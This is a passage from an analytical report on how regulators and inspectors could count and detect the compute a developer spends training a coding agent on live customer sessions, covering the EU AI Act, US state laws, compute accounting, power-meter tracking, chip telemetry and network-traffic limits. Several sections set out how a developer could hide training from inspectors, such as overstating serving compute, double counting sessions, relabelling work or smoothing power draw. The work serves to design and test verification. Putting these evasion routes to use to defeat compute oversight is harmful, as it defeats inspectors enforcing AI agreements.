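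A customer's payment for the work doesn't determine how a regulator should classify it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass this threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

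The European Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider has to calculate the cumulative amount. The AI Act's recital 111 describes this as computation for activities with the intention of making the model more capable "prior to deployment", and its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning in this passage, but their general rule that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities" is broad enough to include it.

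Under either definition, the 6N update counts as training. The phrase "prior to deployment" probably doesn't exempt a model already in service, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model, including work after its release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider whose initial estimate falls below the threshold must monitor compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it. That requirement would make little sense if the count stopped at launch. Each new checkpoint also receives its update before its own deployment.

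The guidelines are less clear about the customer's session. The model generated a large part of the session log, but the guidelines don't specify whether that text becomes synthetic data when the developer later trains on it. If it does, the provider should count "the forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data", because the log isn't public. In the Commission's example of this rule, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and counts all 100.

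If it does, the rule on discarded samples could have a very large effect. A developer that chooses 1% of its customers' sessions to train on has, in a sense, discarded the other 99%. The table applies three readings of the rule to a year of the illustrative cycles (1,752 cycles of five hours each).

| What counts as training | One year at f = 1% | One year at f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
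| Updates and the serving of sessions used in them | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Updates and all serving | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Suppose a model has used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by release and then learns from 1% of its traffic. It would reach the threshold in about 59 years if only updates counted, and in 21 months if all serving counted. If it learned from all of its traffic (f = 1), it would get there in about seven months if only updates counted, and in a little over five on the other readings.

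The widest reading is hard to defend. The Commission counts all 100 samples because the developer had to generate them to find the best 10. But a coding agent's other customers would have received their answers even if the developer had kept no sessions for training. The recital's reference to intention also supports excluding ordinary serving.

The sessions that the developer does use are harder to classify. They count under the general rule because they contributed to the model's capabilities, but the developer produced them to answer a customer. A rule based on purpose would exclude them, but applying it would require judging the purpose of a free plan or a subsidised subscription. Counting 8N for each trained token avoids that judgement and raises the total for learning by only a third.

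The guidelines settle some of the other terms in the cost formula. They exclude evaluations and the training of reward models and critics. They don't list running a judge over customers' sessions, as opposed to training one, among the exclusions. The general rule suggests that running it counts, since the judge's scores determine the update. The case for counting the passes that compute old-policy and reference probabilities is even stronger, because their results go directly into the update calculation.

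Providers may leave out the "recomputation of activations to save memory", activations being the intermediate results of a forward pass. Repeating the customer's forward pass during the update also saves memory, so a provider that counted serving might try to use this exclusion to avoid counting the pass twice, which would bring 8N back to 6N. The exclusion more naturally covers recomputation within a training step, but its wording isn't limited to that.

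A provider can estimate its total compute from the model's structure or from its hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak rate and average utilisation. For the illustrative update with f = 1, 133 chips running for 18,000 seconds at 40% of a peak 10¹⁵ FLOP per second give 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as the 6N rule. The provider must know the utilisation for this method to be accurate. If it assumed 40% for serving chips that averaged 10%, it would overstate serving compute fourfold. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a 4-bit forward pass adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one, even though it takes less chip time.

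The European Commission's guidelines apply a separate test to companies that adapt someone else's model, based on whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor attributes 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 to its own training, which would be nearly six times the compute used for the model it started from. If Cursor counts compute the same way as the Commission, it passed the threshold long before any single live update could have made the difference. A smaller company that only trained an open model on live customer use could take years to reach it.

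### American state laws

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Updates from live sessions fit this definition more easily than they fit the EU recital, because the law names reinforcement learning and sets no cut-off at deployment. But it has no separate rule for generated data, so it is unclear whether the compute used in a customer's session counts as part of the reinforcement learning or whether the session only supplied data for it. An inspector applying New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 would have to check those laws for an answer to the same question.

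The answer would rarely change a model's status under the Californian threshold. Even with f = 1, a year of the illustrative cycles adds only 1.7% of 10²⁶ operations if serving is excluded and 2.2% if it is included.

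## Whether a compute account can reveal the learning

A developer's terms of service set only a loose upper limit on the share of traffic it trains on, so an inspector might try to estimate that share from the computation done on the developer's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called compute accounting. The inspector estimates how much computation the chips did, checks the work the developer declares, and examines any computation that work doesn't account for. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the total, the same chips can't have carried out a large secret project.

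Compute accounting covers one of the four checks in Baker and colleagues' scheme, that known data centres did nothing beyond what the developer declared. The inspector must separately confirm that the declared work took place (partly by re-running samples of it), that it complied with the rules, and that the developer has no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues count chips because AI chips have few uses outside AI and take up a lot of space, whereas electricity has many other uses and data and algorithms take up almost no space.

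### Two ways to balance the account

Chip-hours are fairly easy to count, but they don't reveal how many operations a chip performed. Baker and colleagues put the range of utilisation at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Their first method therefore converts the declared operations into the time they should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

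The inspector compares the result with the active chip-hours, which electricity meters can record. The inspector assumes utilisation near the highest level the developer could achieve. Otherwise a developer with unusually efficient software could finish the declared work early and use the spare hours in secret.

The second method compares operations with operations:

total hardware operations = power × operations per second per watt, added up over the period

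hardware operations accounted for = declared operations × (hardware utilisation / model utilisation)

Model utilisation counts each necessary operation once. Hardware utilisation also counts repeats, which are common in training because chips often recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. Setting the ratio between the two to 1 assumes there are no repeats. In serving, the two figures are normally equal, so this method is easier to apply to a site that only serves customers.

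Suppose a site has 100 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and all of them were active for ten hours. The site serves a model with 32 billion active parameters, the same number as Composer 2, and also does some permitted training. The utilisation figures are illustrative.

| Declared work | Tokens | Operations | Utilisation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 5.06 billion | 3.24 × 10²⁰ | 10% | 900 |
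| Training | 0.75 billion | 1.44 × 10²⁰ | 40% | 100 |
| Total declared | | 4.68 × 10²⁰ | | 1,000 |
| Total measured | | | | 1,000 |

The account balances only because the inspector assumed the correct utilisation. If the inspector had assumed 12% for serving, the declared serving would account for only 750 chip-hours, and an honest developer would have to explain the other 150. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the developer reaches 12% while the inspector assumes 10%, the account still balances, but the developer has 150 spare chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is enough to train on 22% of the tokens it served.

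The second method can also produce a false alarm. If the training run repeats its whole forward pass to save memory, it performs 8N operations per token instead of 6N. The site's true total is then 5.16 × 10²⁰ operations, and an inspector who assumes the run repeats nothing will find 9% of that total unexplained.

To reduce false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate what a developer can achieve in practice, and perhaps help it reach that level. They also describe a third method, which compares the chips' power use and data traffic with the patterns expected from the declared work. Much of the equipment for all three methods still needs to be developed and tested against determined cheats.

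*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simpler calculation for cloud companies. They would multiply each customer's number of chips by their active seconds, peak rate and utilisation, then report the totals to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to auditors twice a year. A company that couldn't measure utilisation could assume a default, but a default of 40% would make the site above appear to have done about three times as many operations as it did. That may be accurate enough to show whether a customer is anywhere near a training threshold, but it is too imprecise to detect a discrepancy of a few per cent.

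### How much a live loop leaves over

In deployment learning, the compute used to generate episodes can be truthfully recorded as customer service. An inspector can re-run a session and confirm that the agent produced those answers. Only scoring the episodes, updating the agent and evaluating new checkpoints can use compute that the account leaves unexplained.

Extending the earlier formula for update chip-hours to cover the other work gives the added chip time as a share of serving time:

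added share = 3f × (serving utilisation / update utilisation) + s

Here s is the chip time for scoring and evaluations, also as a share of serving time. If the developer declares none of this work, the inspector raises an alarm when the added share exceeds the tolerance ε, which happens when:

f > (ε − s) / (3 × serving utilisation / update utilisation)

If utilisation is 10% for serving and 40% for updating, as in the illustration, and scoring and evaluations take no chip time, the added share is 0.75f. A developer would then exceed a tolerance of 5% of serving time only by training on more than about 6.7% of its traffic, or 7.0% if the tolerance applied to all chip time. The 5% is also an assumption, because Baker and colleagues ask only that declared work explain a "sufficiently high fraction" of the total.

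The table shows the smallest traffic share that would raise an alarm under other assumptions. Updates run at 40% utilisation throughout.

| Tolerance | Counting chip-hours, serving at 10% | Counting chip-hours, serving at 20% | Counting operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

At the same tolerance, counting operations is four times as sensitive as counting chip-hours when serving runs at 10%, because an update fits many operations into little chip time. But an inspector may find it hard to achieve the same tolerance, because the energy a chip needs per operation depends on the type of operation, data movement, clock speed and temperature. Baker and colleagues warn that a set of measurements may yield only a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training and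 another if it was serving.

Scoring can leave a larger remainder than the updates. If a judge as large as the agent read every session at 40% utilisation, it would use 25% as much chip time as serving. That is five times the tolerance, before counting any updates. The developer could avoid this by scoring with ordinary software, or by declaring the judge as a check on quality or abuse, and that description might well be true. Evaluations in the earlier example used about 2% as much chip time as serving. If the developer left them undeclared, the threshold for f would fall from 6.7% to 4%. The developer could declare them too, although an inspector might ask why a supposedly unchanged model needs a full set of tests every five hours.

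A developer can still learn something while staying below the threshold, though more slowly. In a cycle of 5 billion tokens, 6.7% is about 3,300 sessions of 100,000 tokens each. In the earlier example, measuring a habit that raises the rate of kept edits by one percentage point reasonably well took about 40,000 sessions. Gathering that many would take 12 cycles, or 60 hours, and the oldest sessions would be stale by then.

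The threshold would hardly slow a bigger product. If it served 75 billion tokens in a cycle, it could train on 5 billion of them and stay at the threshold. Whether a compute account would expose a loop like Composer's therefore depends on Cursor's total traffic, which Jackson and colleagues don't give.

Watching for longer reduces random errors. If each cycle's estimate were off by about 5% at random, the average over 100 cycles (three weeks) would be off by about 0.5%, so a steady remainder of 3% would stand out. A wrong assumption about utilisation doesn't average out, because it shifts every cycle's estimate in the same direction.

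The length of the accounting period matters more for periodic training than for continuous training. If a developer trained on 5% of its half-year's traffic in one go, the training would occupy the whole site for about a week. A half-yearly account would show a remainder of less than 4%, which is within tolerance, while a weekly account would show a week of compute use that could not be attributed to serving customers. A continuous loop of the same size would leave the same small remainder in both accounts.

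### A site declared as inference only

Compute accounting is most useful when a developer declares that a site only serves customers, because any substantial training there would contradict the declaration. The inspector may not be able to prove that training took place, but can set an upper bound on how much could have occurred.

If the 100-chip site declared only serving, a 5% tolerance would leave up to 50 of its 1,000 chip-hours unexplained. At 40% utilisation, that is enough to train the served model on 375 million tokens. A cautious inspector would assume 60% utilisation, the top of the range Erben and colleagues give for training, which raises the limit to about 560 million tokens, or roughly a tenth of the traffic. This limit depends on the model's size, because the developer could use the same number of operations to train a model a tenth as large on ten times as many tokens.

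*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a statistical test for detecting when a site replaces inference with a training run. Deployment learning is harder to detect because inference continues and the training only adds to it.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains why a busy site is a good place to hide work. In an energy-based account, the amount of computation a developer can hide is roughly the amount of declared work times the uncertainty about its energy use per operation, divided by the least energy per operation that hidden work could use. If declared work fills half of a site's capacity and the uncertainty is a tenth of the hidden work's energy use per operation, the developer can hide computation equal to 5% of capacity. Uncertainty about the energy used by other equipment adds a little more. Re-running declared work can reduce the uncertainty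 about its energy use, but it doesn't measure how efficiently the hidden work runs.

The developer could also hide training by overstating the computation it uses to serve customers. Baker and colleagues list several ways, such as declaring the same work more than once or padding the code with calculations that the chips never perform. Agent sessions make overstatement easy because each call sends the context again, and the servers normally reuse their stored results. If the developer claimed to have recalculated everything, it could declare up to 25 times as many operations as the session in the earlier example needed. An overstatement that large would easily hide the real update. Baker and colleagues would require developers to make reasonable use of stored results and keep duplicate work rare.

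Even a perfect account covers only the site it describes. The tokens from a 5-billion-token cycle are about 20 gigabytes at four bytes each, so a developer could quickly send them to another building. Updating on all of them would take an average of 133 chips there, and the developer could send back the changes to the weights as a few gigabytes. The inference-only site's account would show no training, even though its model was learning from every customer. The inspector therefore needs accounts from every site the developer can use, including rented ones.

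### A site with declared, permitted training

In the balanced account above, the developer declares training on 750 million tokens. These could be licensed code or 15% of the tokens from customers' sessions. The number of operations and the chip time are the same in both cases, so a developer with permission to train can switch to customer data without having to hide any computation.

Checking the form of the training code wouldn't identify the source either. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the new weights equal the old weights plus a simple function of the gradients, which would stop a developer from passing off some other calculation as training. But they note that both ordinary training and reinforcement-learning methods such as PPO fit this form.

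Physical monitoring has a related weakness. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that learns the patterns of electric current supplied to the chips during declared work, then flags anything unusual. Once the declared examples include even a little training, the monitor starts to miss hidden training. It raises no extra alarms on declared work, so the inspector has no sign of the failure.

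The account still limits the total amount of training. If the developer declared 750 million tokens but trained on 2 billion, it would need another 167 chip-hours, far more than a 5% tolerance allows. An inspector could therefore enforce a cap on the volume of training at this site, but not a ban on training on customers' sessions.

### When generation is missing

If the developer declares its training as reinforcement learning, the inspector can also check whether the account includes compute for generating the episodes the model learns from. In simulated training, the developer has to generate these episodes. Generating 750 million tokens at 2N operations each and 10% utilisation would take 133 chip-hours, more than the 100 needed for the update, and discarded attempts would add to that. If the account shows 100 chip-hours of reinforcement-learning updates and no generation, the episodes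 probably came from somewhere else.

The episodes may have come from customers, but the developer may instead have generated them at another site, as Cursor did for Composer 2 using servers in several regions. It may also have trained on old episodes or on episodes bought from another company. Or it may have used each batch several times, which would reduce the expected generation but not eliminate it. Four passes over each batch would cut it to a quarter.

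The inspector can narrow down the possible sources by adding up the developer's accounts across all its sites and asking what ran the agent's tools. Simulated workspaces like Composer 2's run on ordinary processors, which an account of AI chips leaves out, but someone still has to pay for them. If the developer has neither generation nor simulated workspaces at any site, customers' sessions become a much more likely source.

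A developer could try to fill the gap by relabelling 133 chip-hours of customer service as simulated generation. Its declared serving would then fall by 15%, and the inspector could compare the new figure with the tokens customers paid for. The inspector would learn more from the customers' bills, which the developer has little business reason to falsify, than from the chips.

Fine-tuning on only the sessions that customers liked amounts to reinforcement learning, but the developer could call it supervised fine-tuning. The inspector would then lose the clue, because supervised training uses examples that already exist and gives no reason to expect any generation.

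Compute per token doesn't distinguish the two, since both take about 6N operations. In the basic reinforcement-learning update, the developer only has to multiply the result by a score, which adds almost no compute, and it can avoid methods that need extra passes. Dropping the disliked sessions even reduces the total training compute. An inspector who suspects this has to find out where the training examples came from and how the developer chose them.

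### Openly declared deployment learning

A developer that admits to learning from its customers can list the updates, scoring and evaluations in its compute account alongside the serving. The inspector then uses the account to check the declared amounts. If the 100-chip site used 900 chip-hours for serving and the developer declared that it learns from 10% of the traffic, the updates should take about 68 chip-hours.

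The tolerance now applies to the gap between the training a developer declares and the training it does. A developer that declared training on 1% of its traffic but trained on 10% would leave a remainder of 6.75% of serving time and raise an alarm. If it trained on 5%, the remainder would be 3%, and the inspector would miss it.

A developer that openly declares this training might also count a session twice. The same forward pass serves the customer and produces the episode, so the developer might enter it once as serving and again as generation for reinforcement learning. If the developer declared training on 10% of the traffic, the double count would add 90 chip-hours of work that never happened, enough to train secretly on another 13%. A legal count of training compute can reasonably include a session that the developer trained on, but an account of chip time must include it only once.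 The update's forward pass is a separate entry because the chips run that pass again.

The developer could also overstate how much deployment learning it does and use the extra compute for other training. To catch this, the inspector would have to re-run some of the updates, which is harder for deployment learning than for ordinary training. One of the best protections against faked records is to require a random order for the training data, but Baker and colleagues say this is incompatible with a model that generates its data as it learns.

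Even a truthful compute account does not show what the agent learned. The developer uses the same number of operations whether it rewards Composer for tidy code or for working all day without asking a question. Under a rule that permits tools but forbids general autonomous agents, the choice of reward could decide whether the training was legal.

### The dispute over aggregate figures

This weakness bears on a wider disagreement about what inspectors should measure. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording the network traffic around AI chips and recomputing samples of the work. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with rules that rival countries might agree on. The countries would have to report new models, deploy only approved ones, keep the models' reasoning readable and prevent certain uses.

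Cankaya argues that a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, provides "little information about compliance" with such rules. The hardest violation to find is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which can take exactly as much computation as a permitted use. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, so that inspectors can later examine any they choose.

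The case for aggregate figures concerns a different kind of violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a ban on large training runs. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors check it, and show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation. Inspectors wouldn't need to know what happened in every remaining hour if those hours couldn't add up to a large run. Scher and Thiergart still expect this to be difficult, partly because training may come to need less compute or spread across many small sites.

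Separating training compute from other compute can also save inspectors effort. Baker and colleagues point out that under a rule covering only AI development, inspectors could establish how much compute went into development and examine only that part. This could detect deployment learning if the developer recorded the updates as development, because inspectors would then find the customers' sessions in the training data. If the developer recorded the updates as routine maintenance of its service, inspectors would not examine them.

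Both positions use compute figures alongside other evidence. Cankaya keeps resource accounting as a supporting check, in which inspectors compare the tokens or gradients the hardware produced with how busy it should have been. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors can verify the split of compute alongside other facts, such as where training data came from. The two disagree about how much to rely on aggregate figures while better evidence is unavailable.

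In the online comments on *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, one reader argues for using coarse signals now. Cloud companies already collect data on how their chips behave, and inspectors could use it to classify work as training, inference or "potentially training". A "potentially training" result would lead to an inspection and wouldn't have to prove anything by itself. Another reader replies to Cankaya that false alarms would help cheats, who could stay within the normal range of error while inspectors learned to dismiss anomalies. That reader had automated inspection software in mind, but false alarms would also help hide a steady training loop that takes 3% of a site's serving time.

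For deployment learning, Cankaya's objection is stronger. Training on 1% of traffic adds 0.75% to chip time in the illustrative case, and even a much larger training loop looks like any other training once the developer has permission to train. The argument from remaining chip-hours works better against secretly training a large new model, which takes far more computation than updating an existing agent.

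But a percentage tolerance can be too loose even for that purpose. A 5% tolerance leaves the equivalent of 500 chips unexplained on a site with 10,000 chips, and 5,000 on a site with 100,000. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, so 5,000 chips would be enough. At 40% utilisation, those 5,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, six times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The inspector would need a tolerance under 1% to keep the larger site's unexplained capacity below 1,000 chips.

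## Signs of training in power use and network traffic

An update that takes under 1% of a site's chip time can be smaller than the margin of error in a compute account. But training follows a different pattern from serving, because the chips in a training run work in step and exchange large amounts of data. An inspector can look for both signs without knowing how many operations the developer declared.

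### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, many copies of the model process different parts of a batch at the same time. Each copy calculates a gradient, and the copies then combine their gradients so that they all make the same change to the weights. Thousands of chips therefore calculate together, pause to communicate and start again about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while communicating, and calculation takes 55% to 80% of each cycle according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

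*EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a 50,000-chip job whose power draw swings between 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating. Electricity companies can record such cycles from outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, an American utility, that included a data-centre cycle about every 2.5 seconds (0.4 Hz), which at first looked like a problem with the grid's stability.

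Copies of a model that serve customers don't need to wait for each other. Each copy's power use varies because a chip draws more power when it reads a prompt than when it writes an answer, but requests arrive at irregular times, so the swings of separate copies don't line up. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) found repeated swings during steady serving, but no large periodic drops. In its fine-tuning measurements, power dropped at regular intervals when the program paused to save a checkpoint.

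Reinforcement learning mixes the two patterns. If one group of chips generates attempts and another trains on them, one may spend much of its time waiting for the other, as Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang explain in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that chips generating attempts for the Olmo 3 models drew about 600 watts each, while the training chips drew only 130 to 220 watts because they had to wait for new attempts. In a live loop, the training chips can wait until a whole batch of customers' sessions has arrived and then process it at full power.

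### Detecting the rhythm at a power meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham used the simulated power draw of a data centre to evaluate their test for hidden training. The rhythm of a real training run's power draw drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link is congested. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

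Their tracker, a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, follows the rhythm as it moves. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. For each frequency in a frame, it calculates:

contrast = ln(strength at this frequency / median strength in the frame)

The tracker then chooses one frequency in each frame to form the path with the highest score:

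score = (sum of the contrasts − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

Each step is 0.0625 Hz. The penalty for moving makes it harder to get a high score by joining up random peaks. One simulated recording of serving scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 that gave a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, even with strong drift.

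The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, the high and low parts of a cycle largely cancelled out and detection fell to 32%.

These results come entirely from simulation. The model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built their own model of serving and did not check it against real power records.

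The simulated run was also much larger than a live update is likely to be, accounting for 90% of the site's peak AI power. The simulated sites also ran eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, each using 1.25% of peak power, and the researchers set the threshold so that these would rarely raise an alarm. The tracker still detected every run when the main job's share fell to 20%, the smallest share they tested.

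In the earlier example, training on 1% of a 5-billion-token cycle would occupy 208 chips for about two minutes. At a site with 10,000 chips serving customers, those 208 chips would add about 2% to the load, close to the size of the jobs the threshold is meant to ignore. At a site with a few hundred chips, the same update would stand out much more.

The update's short length also makes it harder to detect. It lasts two minutes, less than half of a five-minute recording, and the score averages over the whole recording. If each training step used 2 million tokens, the update would have 25 steps of about 4.6 seconds each, a rhythm of about 0.2 Hz, which is below the range the tracker searches. The inspector could use shorter recordings to isolate the update or search lower frequencies, but it is hard to do both because detecting slow rhythms requires longer recordings.

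Repeated updates would make a training loop easier to tell from false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 288 five-minute recordings in a day would produce about three false alarms. A loop that updated the model every five hours would make about five updates a day. If the tracker detected most of them, the inspector might recognise the loop because its alarms came every five hours.

Activity other than training can also trigger an alarm. The power controller on an Nvidia A100 chip produced its own oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz when the load varied. Servers that only process prompts, or that process a large batch of stored requests, may also run in cycles that resemble training.

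The rhythm can also be missing for an innocent reason, because operators smooth their power use to protect the grid. Southern Company, another American utility, limits a data centre's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3%. If the operator smooths the load with stored energy, a meter between the energy store and the chips would still record the rhythm.

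Total energy is an even weaker clue to a small update. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that, in its worst case, a power record alone cannot exclude hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. With the most helpful extra information, the figure falls to 5.9%. The update in the example uses about 0.3% of the serving chips' capacity, well below both figures.

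### Probes and counters on individual chips

An inspector with access to individual chips can look for the model update itself. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 930 five-second recordings from a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The recordings cover 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle chip. The paper's classifier distinguished training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

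The clearest sign was the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power than in the passes before it, and the dip has a recognisable shape. Low-rank adaptation, a common fine-tuning method, trains only a small set of added weights and produces a shorter dip. A developer could reasonably choose this method for frequent updates.

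A five-second recording taken at random would rarely coincide with an update that lasts two minutes in every five hours. The continuous monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* suits a live loop better. In tests on one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training that interrupted serving, including some only about five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised no false alarms in 28.5 minutes of serving, but that is too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour, or about 6,000 an hour across a thousand chips. The tests also used a model with only 168 million parameters.

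Coding agents' work is especially hard to distinguish from training because they read so much text, and a chip reading a prompt works much as it does in training. The same study tested a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had hardened against disguised training, and the classifier labelled every sample of prompt reading as training. Their original classifier mislabelled only 2.4% of those samples, but it missed one of the study's hidden training runs entirely. A site running many coding agents could therefore set off constant false alarms unless the inspector trained the classifier on plenty of genuine prompt reading.

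*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters already built into Nvidia chips. These give readings of nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. A classifier that used 30 seconds of readings at a time identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. It caught 98.9% of training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other samples.

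With those error rates, an inspector looking for a small loop would get mostly false alarms. If updates occupy 0.75% as much chip time as serving, 10,000 samples from the site would include about 74 of training. The classifier would flag 73 of them, along with about 304 samples of ordinary serving, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. The real proportion could be higher or lower, because Rahman and Tajdari did not test servers with many simultaneous users or jobs spread over more than one machine. Their results also assume that the operator can't alter the counters, and preventing that would require secure hardware.

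All these methods can lose accuracy when an operator deliberately disguises training. The telemetry classifier's detection rate fell to 43% for the hardest kind of disguise it had not seen before. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught 48% to 88% of its hardest cases, or at least 98% with an additional rule. At the facility meter, the most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but the tracker still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small-scale test, training a model equally well with that disguise took 93% more compute. The one-day result doesn't carry over to a live loop, which would give the tracker only a few minutes of training a day.

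### Traffic between servers

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype that monitors traffic between two servers with four Nvidia A100 chips in total. Averaged over five minutes, training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes a second that serving sent. When the model produced images, serving traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. The researchers proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

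The gap comes from the size of the gradients. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a full set of gradients at two bytes each is about 1.3 terabytes, and each copy of the model has to exchange that much at every training step. A serving copy only receives requests and sends answers, traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate at about 1 megabyte a second for a group of 72 chips.

The chips that share one copy of a large model also exchange a lot of data while serving, so the limit has to apply to traffic between groups of chips. It therefore has no effect on deployment learning that fits inside one group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a group may contain dozens or a few hundred chips, so the 208 chips in the example might all belong to a single group.

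The researchers did not test reinforcement learning or low-rank adaptation, and they warn that the limits may not work against either. Reinforcement learning combines a lot of generation with a little training, and low-rank adaptation has fewer gradients to exchange. A live loop uses reinforcement learning and may use low-rank adaptation, so the 100,000-fold gap may not apply. Their software also ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify its reports.

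### Moving new checkpoints to the servers

Even if the update stays within one group, the developer has to send the new weights to every group that serves customers. A full copy of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is 1 terabyte, while compressed changes like Cursor's are a few gigabytes (the table assumes 5).

| Transfer to one serving group | Size | Time on a 100-gigabit link | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
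|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1 terabyte | 80 seconds | 11.6 days |
| Compressed changes | 5 gigabytes | 0.4 seconds | 83 minutes |

A strict limit of 1 megabyte a second would therefore rule out sending full copies every five hours, but compressed changes would still arrive in time. Either transfer would trigger the prototype's other alert, which is set off by more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. If the developer had 20 serving groups, sending a full copy to all of them would move 20 terabytes, and doing so every five hours would move about 96 terabytes a day.

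Unlike gradient exchange, this traffic flows mainly in one direction and then stops. In a live loop, similar amounts of data would repeatedly reach all the serving groups at about the same time. I think this pattern may be easier to find than a two-minute update on a few chips, since every group has to receive the result.

However, ordinary operations can produce the same traffic. A developer loads weights when it adds servers for the busiest hours, replaces failed machines, restarts its software or switches a group of servers to another model. It may also release a new version that it trained entirely on simulated tasks, or return to an old version after a fault. Some of these operations happen on a daily schedule, so regular transfers don't prove that the developer is loading a new checkpoint.

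Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading a model exceeded their limit even when the site only served customers. They suggest allowing infrequent bursts, but an exception generous enough for normal operations might also cover a new checkpoint every five hours. They also suggest sending all weights through a server the inspector trusts, which would check that the developer is allowed to use them. The inspector could then examine each new checkpoint, but a loop like Cursor's would require about five checks a day, and each check would have to establish whether the weights are new.

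### Whose data the update used

Detecting an update does not show that its data came from customers' sessions. This limit applies to power and traffic records as well as compute accounts, because a training step on a customer's session draws much the same power as one on licensed code and produces the same volume of gradients. Rahman and Tajdari regard the inability to identify training content as an advantage, because developers can accept monitoring that doesn't expose their data.

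An alarm doesn't always mean that the weights changed. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* also flagged every sample from a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them all. It did the same for undeclared work unrelated to AI.

The order of events can provide circumstantial evidence. If session logs move to the training servers, an update follows, and new weights reach the whole fleet a few hours after the sessions, deployment learning is a plausible explanation. But the developer may have moved the logs to investigate abuse or calculate bills, and trained on something else. Updates that shrank whenever customer traffic fell, such as over a holiday, would be stronger evidence, since simulated training need not follow customers' schedules. A busy product might never show this pattern, because the developer could fill a batch of the same size even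 on the quietest day. The inspector would then need a record of the training inputs that could be matched to particular sessions.

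## Checking whether the served model has changed, and why

If a rule forbids deployment learning altogether, the developer declares one set of weights when the rule takes effect and must use those weights for every later answer to a customer. The inspector needs to know which weights the developer declared and whether its servers still use them, but doesn't have to catch an update in progress.

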